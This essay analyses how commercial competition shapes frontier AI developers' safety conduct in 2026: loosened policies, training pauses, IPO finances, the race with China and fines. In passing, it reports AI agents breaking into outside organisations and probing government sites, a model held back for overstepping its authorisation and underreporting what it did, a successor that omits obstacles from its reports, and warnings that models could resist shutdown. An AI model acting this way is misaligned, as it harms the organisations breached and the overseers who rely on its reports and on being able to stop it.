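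The firm is extra cautious because it might have to pay for the harm twice, once in each period. If the first payment would bankrupt the firm, this extra caution disappears.

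## What developers have done under commercial pressure

If competition makes developers less cautious, they can be expected to drop precautions that could weaken their competitive position and keep those that require little sacrifice. Their conduct since 2018 only partly fits that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened promises to hold back, but in the second half of 2026 they also stopped training runs, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell. Most of these stoppages were short and followed an embarrassing incident, so they are weaker evidence of caution than they first appear.

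### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the 2013 race model, a company that meant this would have an enmity close to zero towards a careful rival, so it would have little reason to cut back on safety to win. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals count as careful, and it has kept competing with Anthropic despite Anthropic's focus on safety.

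OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take outside money but capped the returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. OpenAI argued that it could not otherwise raise the money that frontier models require. That may well be true, but it also supports the critics' point that the need for capital changed the structure.

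Elon Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a federal jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the accusation was right.

Companies have also written exceptions into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a similar exception since 2024.

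The reasoning for letting a company relax its rules when another does is that one more careless developer adds little danger once another has created it. This is plausible for misuse, because a second model that gives instructions for making a virus makes little difference if anyone can already get them from the first. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each company's system can fail separately. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the second company nearly doubles the risk. If every company has such an exception, one company's shortcut, or a false rumour of one, could also lead all of them to relax their rules.

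Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 its policy had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model's result for public capabilities, in which a leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic argued that if only careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace. Whether or not that is right, the change is the best single piece of evidence for the incentive argument, because Anthropic gave up the promise in the circumstances where keeping it would most damage its competitive position. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise.

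### Revenue, fixed costs and votes

Much of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, which its listing revealed in detail, comes from contracts for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. The SpaceX contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue from July to September. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts Anthropic's computing agreements for the next decade at $475 billion and reports that the company can't cancel most of them.

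Customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use and can use less. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* relays Anthropic's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its finances. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who is often critical of the company, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. By a rough calculation that treats all of Anthropic's costs as fixed, an 11% drop in revenue would wipe out that profit. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, just five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. On the same assumption about costs, losing one of average size among those five would cut revenue by 5% and profit by nearly half.

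Still, Anthropic is not short of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion. He attributes its net loss of $80.7 billion for the same months to an accounting rule that made the company revalue certain notes as its share price rose. By his count, it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, enough to pay for the whole SpaceX contract. Anthropic could afford to wait a few months for a safer model. The pressure on it comes from its planned growth, and it chose to sign the contracts that make slower growth so expensive.

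The prospectus supports part of the critics' case. In it, Anthropic warns that competitive pressure could draw it away from its mission, newmoney reports. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. However, a prospectus is meant to attract investors, which gives the company a reason to sound more commercial than it is.

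Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that shareholders and investors press the leading companies to build fast, and that share listings could add to the pressure. Anthropic has done a good deal to limit shareholders' control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters through a single share with no right to profits. A columnist complains in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have no voice at all. This could help safety, because investors who want faster releases can't vote the directors out.

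But the arrangement protects the founders' judgement, whatever that turns out to be. Mowshowitz points out that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and must consider the people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. A low share price would still make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares.

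### Coxon's charge and the replies

On 8 September 2026, after quitting Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Straits Times reports that his posts were viewed more than 170 million times within a week and drew a lot of support from employees at AI companies. In late July, more than 1,000 staff at the major companies had signed a petition asking for a way to slow development.

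Coxon criticized the race itself more than any particular test that a company had skipped, so his resignation is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic cut a precaution to keep up. The support he received makes it hard to treat him as one disgruntled employee, although people who agree with a viral post are more likely to speak up than colleagues who don't.

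His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that the danger was serious but was still working for Anthropic. Amodei responded four days after the post with his call for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by training carefully and holding models back. That is a fair point about the size of the risk, but it doesn't answer the complaint that companies impose whatever risk remains on people who never agreed to it.

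Amodei's larger defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a developer gains recruits or customers by being careful, its rivals will copy it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He accepts that competition can also lower standards, and that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, which speeds up everyone else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies on dangerous capabilities within a year of Anthropic's in 2023, which gives his view some support. But companies may also copy looser rules, such as the one Anthropic introduced when it revised its policy in February 2026.

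### The pauses of 2026

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The public can more easily check how much a company gave up when it announces the sacrifice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did several times from August onwards.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What came before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | Two weeks, with its largest run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | Training resumed |
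| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (September) | About a week, by one account | Agents' unauthorised use of the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | Disappointing internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next main model (November) | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | A planned start in January |

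When OpenAI paused in August, it also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause did not prevent the September incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that OpenAI had paused twice in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October. But in mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described OpenAI as having "only recently resumed", so some of the work may have stayed on hold for longer.

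Both pauses delayed future models while existing ones stayed on sale, which kept the immediate cost down. But they led to a lasting change, a system called Control Room. According to The Insider, it can stop any of OpenAI's research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output. Each job that uses an agent needs an approved safety case, and a second model monitors the one in training. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research stops until someone repairs it. OpenAI supplied this description, and 35 seconds is a long delay for software. But the system slows down the company's own researchers to prevent harm that customers would never see, and commercial incentives do least to encourage that kind of precaution.

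Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell. OpenAI said it did so because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The model would have come out in October. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the original release date. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI claimed the new model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

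It is less clear whether the delay fixed the problem. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card describes a model about as well aligned as the original GPT-6 Astra, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 for a similar fault. It may have been willing to reject a model worse than its current product without insisting on a much better one.

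Anthropic first responded to its own incidents much as OpenAI had. After its models breached three organisations, it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He suggested at the same time that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta had also found previously unknown breaches when it reviewed its testing after the Hugging Face attack, so an incident may have influenced its delay too.

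The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is different because, by his account, no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, mainly from teams that make models more capable or run them. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has now slowed down on its own, at least briefly, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that it would not.

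Amodei calls the six-week delay a substantial sacrifice, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead. But in Gan's model of three competing labs, halving a three-month lead lowers the leader's chance of winning only from 38.5% to about 36%. The delay is also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes Amodei's admission that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

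Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, but under a simple version of the incentive argument, it should have fallen. However, Anthropic had raised $81 billion only eleven days earlier. Announcing the delay before raising it would have put far more money at risk and been better evidence of the company's priorities.

### What a pause can prove

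A cautious company would stop training after its agents had broken into someone else's servers. So would a company that cared only about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that OpenAI is equally likely to be either kind. If a cautious company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and a merely self-protective one 80% of the time, then the pause should raise the observer's confidence that OpenAI is cautious to

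0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

A delay before anything has gone wrong can be much more informative than one that comes afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cautious company would delay 40% of the time and a self-protective company 10% of the time. A delay would then raise confidence that the company is cautious from 50% to 80%. But a self-protective company may have other reasons to delay, such as impressing legislators or attracting worried researchers. If those reasons raise its figure to 30%, confidence rises only to 57%. Anthropic's delay in November therefore deserves more weight than the pauses in August and September, but its value as evidence depends on what else the company stood to gain.

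OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX is ambiguous in the same way. In August OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to SpaceX's coding tool because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections and wider access to OpenAI's best models. They did not disclose the price. OpenAI may have agreed because the protections solved the problem or because it wanted the business.

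Public information is also lopsided, because companies usually announce a pause but have no reason to disclose a skipped test. But a careful company might delay a model quietly and get no credit.

Better evidence would come from precautions that cost money and bring little publicity. One measure is the share of computing power and staff that a company devotes to safety over several years, confirmed by outside auditors. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, both its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This episode is stronger evidence for the critics than any wording in a policy, because it concerns how a company used a scarce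 resource.

Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work involved a small share of its staff. newmoney reports that the company's revenue per employee over twelve months was $6.6 million, which implies between about 3,000 and 5,300 employees, depending on which twelve months the figure covers. A hundred people would be roughly 2% to 3% of them. The transfer is a real sacrifice if they include senior technical leaders, as Amodei says, but it doesn't transform the company. It will mean more if they are still doing safety work a year from now.

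Developers also delayed releases in earlier years, before any incident had occurred. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, by its own account to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won a huge lead among consumers, so the delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and released it nine months later. Both delays were longer than those of 2026, and they came when the companies had far less revenue and fewer commitments to meet. This fits the incentive argument, though two cases can't establish a trend.

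January will be a more direct test. If Anthropic finds that its safeguards still fall short while OpenAI is winning its customers, extending the delay would be expensive, and a company that was only protecting its reputation would have good reason to declare the work finished.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Many critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. People have made the same complaint about later warnings of catastrophe, since such warnings can make a company's product sound powerful and the company sound like the right one to build it. The Straits Times also describes suspicions that the companies want rules that favour them, and that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, concludes that the warnings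 should inform policy without determining it, because the people giving them have a commercial interest in the rules.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown" and that AI could pose existential risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks before they go public. They do so partly because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company failed to disclose. A company therefore has reason to include such a warning whether or not it is sincere, which makes its motives hard to infer.

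The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus. This gap isn't unique to Anthropic, because securities law exists to protect people who buy shares. But it means that the most detailed account of the company's risks is written for the people who will share its profits, while third parties who would bear any harm have no equivalent.

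The warnings are hard to explain as only marketing, because some of the people giving them gave up or risked valuable shares when they left AI companies, and people rarely do that to advertise a former employer's products. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before its record listing, when his shares in the company had not yet vested. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat, but he didn't know that it would when he refused.

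Their sacrifices show that they meant what they said, but not that the danger is as great as they think. The sacrifices also reveal little about the executives who stayed and became richer. A warning can be both sincere and good for business. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on that combination, since a reputation for safety can change other companies' behaviour only if it helps Anthropic recruit staff or win customers.

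The suspicion about rules is easier to examine, because one can ask whom they would burden most. If every developer of powerful models had to spend $100 million a year on testing, the cost would equal about 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that took in $200 million. A leading company could welcome such a rule as protection from new competitors. But Amodei has also proposed letting regulators block the training of models they consider too dangerous. That power would most restrict the leading developer, which in some months would be Anthropic.

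## Reasons given for staying in the race

Many people who build frontier AI defend competing as the responsible choice. They argue that a careful company can do more good by building frontier AI than by staying out, that slowing down would hand power to China, or that every year of delay leads to more deaths. Amodei draws on all three ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he also asks the industry to slow down. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

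### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet", in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company reasons, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier and not leave it to others. The argument has four premises:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whatever this one does.
2. They would be less careful.
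3. A careful company at the frontier lowers the risk.
4. Joining the race doesn't speed it up, or at least not enough to cancel the benefit.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. A single company can still reasonably take its rivals' plans as given. If Anthropic's founders had stayed out in 2021, OpenAI and Google would have carried on. But if three companies each continue only because they correctly expect the other two to, all three would stop under a rule that bound them all. A company that believes others will build AI anyway therefore has a reason to ask for such a rule as well as a reason to compete. That belief also becomes harder to justify as a company moves ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is now winning, and a leader partly decides how soon anyone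 reaches the next level of capability.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's rivals are less careful than Anthropic. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations during tests. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that it is careful, but its decision to drop its promise to pause is evidence against that. Some rivals may be much more careful than others, in which case Anthropic would achieve little by overtaking only the careful ones.

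One argument that a careful leader lowers the risk is that safety research needs advanced models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from studying them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports the case for access to advanced models, because the outside investigators could not run the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

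However, a company can study a powerful model without rushing to build a stronger one. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, safety researchers can still learn a lot from current models before they need the next generation.

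### Does joining speed up the race?

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the last premise. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful system affects the outcome. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company gets there first and 10% if a careful one does. But when the careful company joins, everyone speeds up, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If the careful company has a chance q of being first, the risk after it joins is

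23% − (10% × q)

This is below 20% only if q is above 30%. If the extra speed adds 6 points instead of 3, q has to be above 60%. Moving faster can improve the company's chance of being first, but it is likely to make its rivals hurry too.

Amodei's "race to the top" could change the result. If rivals copied enough of the careful company's precautions to cut their own risk by 5 percentage points, to 18%, joining would lower the risk even if the company never won. This is the best reply to critics who say that Anthropic has merely added another competitor, but it requires rivals to copy the precautions that matter. Andy Matuschak complains in his notes on Anthropic's essay that the company never explains why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. He also finds no discussion of the incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face.

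In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. This is an example of one company copying another's precaution, but promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than promising to give up a lead. Competitors can also copy a successful product as easily as they can copy a precaution.

Anthropic has acknowledged the danger of speeding up AI development since at least 2023. *Core views* warns against letting safety research accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, and says that Anthropic generally doesn't publish its work on making models more capable. The company also held Claude back in 2022. However, investors have put enormous sums into Anthropic that they might otherwise have divided among fewer developers or kept out of AI. METR found that the company's own progress has also sped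 up. In Gan's model, a third lab raises the risk of catastrophe, although the model assumes that all labs are alike, so none is more careful than the others.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought the end result looked like "an accelerated race". The essay includes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so people must not build it. The commenter argued that even a one-in-three chance of this is high for something one is accelerating towards. Anthropic says that in this scenario it would gather evidence of the danger and warn others. But it also admits that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so it could be very close to a dangerous system before it had any evidence to present.

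Anthropic has a better case for staying in the race in 2026 than it had for entering. If it closed, its competitors could hire its staff and rent its chips, and the race might not slow down much. That case doesn't require Anthropic to lead. Amodei once described the aim as working on models reasonably close to the best available, without racing ahead, and much of the safety research he wants would still be possible with such models.

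### Keeping ahead of China

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. President Trump opposed a slowdown the next month, arguing that America must keep its lead and saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Commentators such as Leavy, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), agree with Trump.

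The argument is strongest if AI brings military power. A country with much better AI might be able to disable its enemies' networks, find their submarines or build an effective missile defence. If China will develop such systems regardless, an American slowdown would only change who controls the technology, without making it less dangerous. The Chinese government also faces no competitive elections or independent courts that could restrain its use of these systems.

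Amodei takes a milder position. He wants companies in democratic countries to slow down, but not so much that China overtakes them. To protect their lead, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, improving defences against model theft, and acting against unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model.

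In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. To Bauschard, it isn't clear which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He notes that factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too, and asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

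### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes for the sake of argument that the first country to build artificial superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. It then argues that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

An AI system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. If nobody controls the system, its builder has gained no advantage. If AI could put one country decisively ahead, a loss of control would be more likely as well as more harmful. Such a lead would require AI to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones.

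Even before the system was finished, a rival that saw it as a threat to its survival might attack the data centres. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose its advantage. And if the project succeeded, the few people in control of the system could dominate their own country, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses less certainty about war, since it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But it adds that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a race could make an existing crisis worse.

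Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. These are the payoffs to one country in their illustration, arranged to fit their description:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
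| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a little trust is enough. But this depends on the low value of 2 assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9, p would have to be above 50%. If it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

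The main disagreement is about what a lone winner would get. Suppose a superintelligent system is worth 20 to a country that controls it and nothing to one that doesn't, while mutual restraint is worth 10. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the country has a better than even chance of keeping control. Someone who thinks control is easy can therefore accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

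Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system it is about to build. If it doesn't build the system, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. It would change its mind if it put the chance of losing control above 20%, or if a verifiable agreement reduced the chance of China building the system to below 10%.

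People who expect AI to bring only an ordinary advantage, such as better drones and faster economic growth, can avoid the trap. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But in that case falling a year behind would not be a disaster, so there would be little reason to accept serious risks for speed.

### How much time a lead can buy

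Rendall and his co-authors judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an all-out American effort to beat China could push it into the race. Alberto thinks, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that China is too far behind OpenAI and Anthropic for a slower pace to endanger the American lead.

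The Tribune's *TechTonic* cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. The gap between the two countries' models has sometimes been much smaller than the gap in spending. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which by DeepSeek's own tests was about as good as OpenAI's o1, first previewed only four months earlier. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says that the gap has narrowed, partly because of export controls, though Nvidia would profit if those controls were loosened.

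However much a country slows down on its own, it can't gain more time for safety work than the length of its lead without falling behind. If it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction g of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after L/(1 − g) months. With an eight-month lead and half the rival's pace, that takes 16 months, in which the leader makes the progress it would have made in eight months at the rival's pace. It has therefore gained eight months for safety work. If the leader slows to a quarter of the rival's pace, the rival catches up in under 11 months, and the leader again gains eight.

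Amodei wants an extra year or two. A country eight months ahead can gain that much time only by extending its lead or by persuading its rival to slow down too. These approaches conflict, because restrictions that keep China behind give it less reason to cooperate. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from governing AI.

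The calculation assumes that the rival moves at a constant speed, whatever the Americans do. But the more Chinese developers rely on copying American models, the more they would slow down when the Americans did, which would make the lead last longer and slowing down safer. Amodei's concern about distillation suggests that he thinks they copy a good deal.

### What a year of delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a delay would mean that other people also die before a cure arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

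With invented figures, suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay then costs 10 million lives, and it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

If AI prevented every death, the figure would be about 0.78 points. Both figures probably overstate the harm of waiting. New treatments need long clinical trials, so a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year. More specialised AI could also find some cures without superintelligence.

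Delay can also prolong other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered viruses. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, and to increase it otherwise.

The answer changes when future generations count, because extinction would also prevent their lives. The table shows how much a one-year delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. It assumes that 800 billion people would live in the future if nothing went wrong.

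| Whose lives count | No other risk of extinction | AI would remove another risk of 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.125 points | 0.175 points |
| People alive now and in the future | 0.001 points | 0.051 points |

If AI is the only threat and future people count, almost any reduction in risk is worth a year's delay. Bostrom notes that he reached a similar result in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. But a year's delay also leaves in place 0.05 points of extinction risk from other causes, so the required reduction in the right-hand column never falls below that figure.

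### Living people and long lives

In his 2026 paper Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by reversing ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

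The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait a year. In the part of his model that deals with timing, people face a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, someone has an 80% chance of reaching the long life if the launch is today. After a year's wait, the chance is 0.975 × (1 − the new risk), which is higher only if a year's research cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points, to below about 18%. The 1-in-40 figure is about three times the world's current death rate. At the current rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough.

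The best waiting times Bostrom finds are often between a few months and a few years. He favours moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing before its full release, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. A company would also have the most to gain from going ahead at that point, so his plan needs someone able to enforce the pause. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm by coming too early and discrediting later ones, pushing the work towards less careful developers, or letting faster chips accumulate so that progress jumps when it ends.

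In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects to leaving out future generations. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first. A reply in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics, and says that philosophers can study this part separately. Häggström's demand for consent is harder to answer, but delay also lacks consent, since the old, the sick and the poor, who Bostrom argues have the most to gain from an early launch, haven't agreed to wait.

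The most important number is how much risk a year of research would remove, and nobody knows it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a year's work to remove a tenth of it gets a reduction of 1 percentage point, well above every figure in the table. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% could not justify a year's delay by its benefit to people alive today, even if it removed the risk entirely. Huang told reporters that there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. If he is right, a delay until then would have only disadvantages. If a less careful competitor takes the lead during a delay, the risk may not fall at all.

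## Rules and agreements meant to change the incentives

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so lawmakers, employees and some chief executives have tried to change the incentives for all developers. By early December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had laws on frontier models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Neither the laws nor the accord limits how fast a company may improve its models.

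### Raising the price of harm

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the larger figure for any firm with a turnover above €500 million. A firm with $65 billion in yearly revenue, close to Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, would face a maximum of

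0.03 × $65 billion = $1.95 billion

The full fine is about 11 days' revenue. Whether it deters a company from releasing a model too early depends on how much the early release would earn. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model adds $250 million a week in revenue and half of that is profit. Releasing it eight weeks early would earn an extra $1 billion in profit, so a company certain to pay the full fine, just under $2 billion, would wait. But if it put the chance of paying at one in four, the expected fine would be about $490 million, and it could expect to profit from skipping any precaution that took more than four weeks.

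The fine is a weaker deterrent against the largest risks. The trillion-dollar firm in the earlier example of external cost expected to gain $9 billion from a release that might cause a global catastrophe. If its revenue was $65 billion, it would still keep about $7 billion of that gain after paying the maximum fine. The Commission would have to charge roughly 14% of revenue to remove the gain.

Still, unlike a court that awards damages, the Commission can act before anyone is hurt. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. A firm that makes a fifth of its sales there would lose $13 billion if it were kept out for a year, far more than the fine. The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models from August 2026.

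Penalties under American state laws are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, an amount the same firm takes in every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

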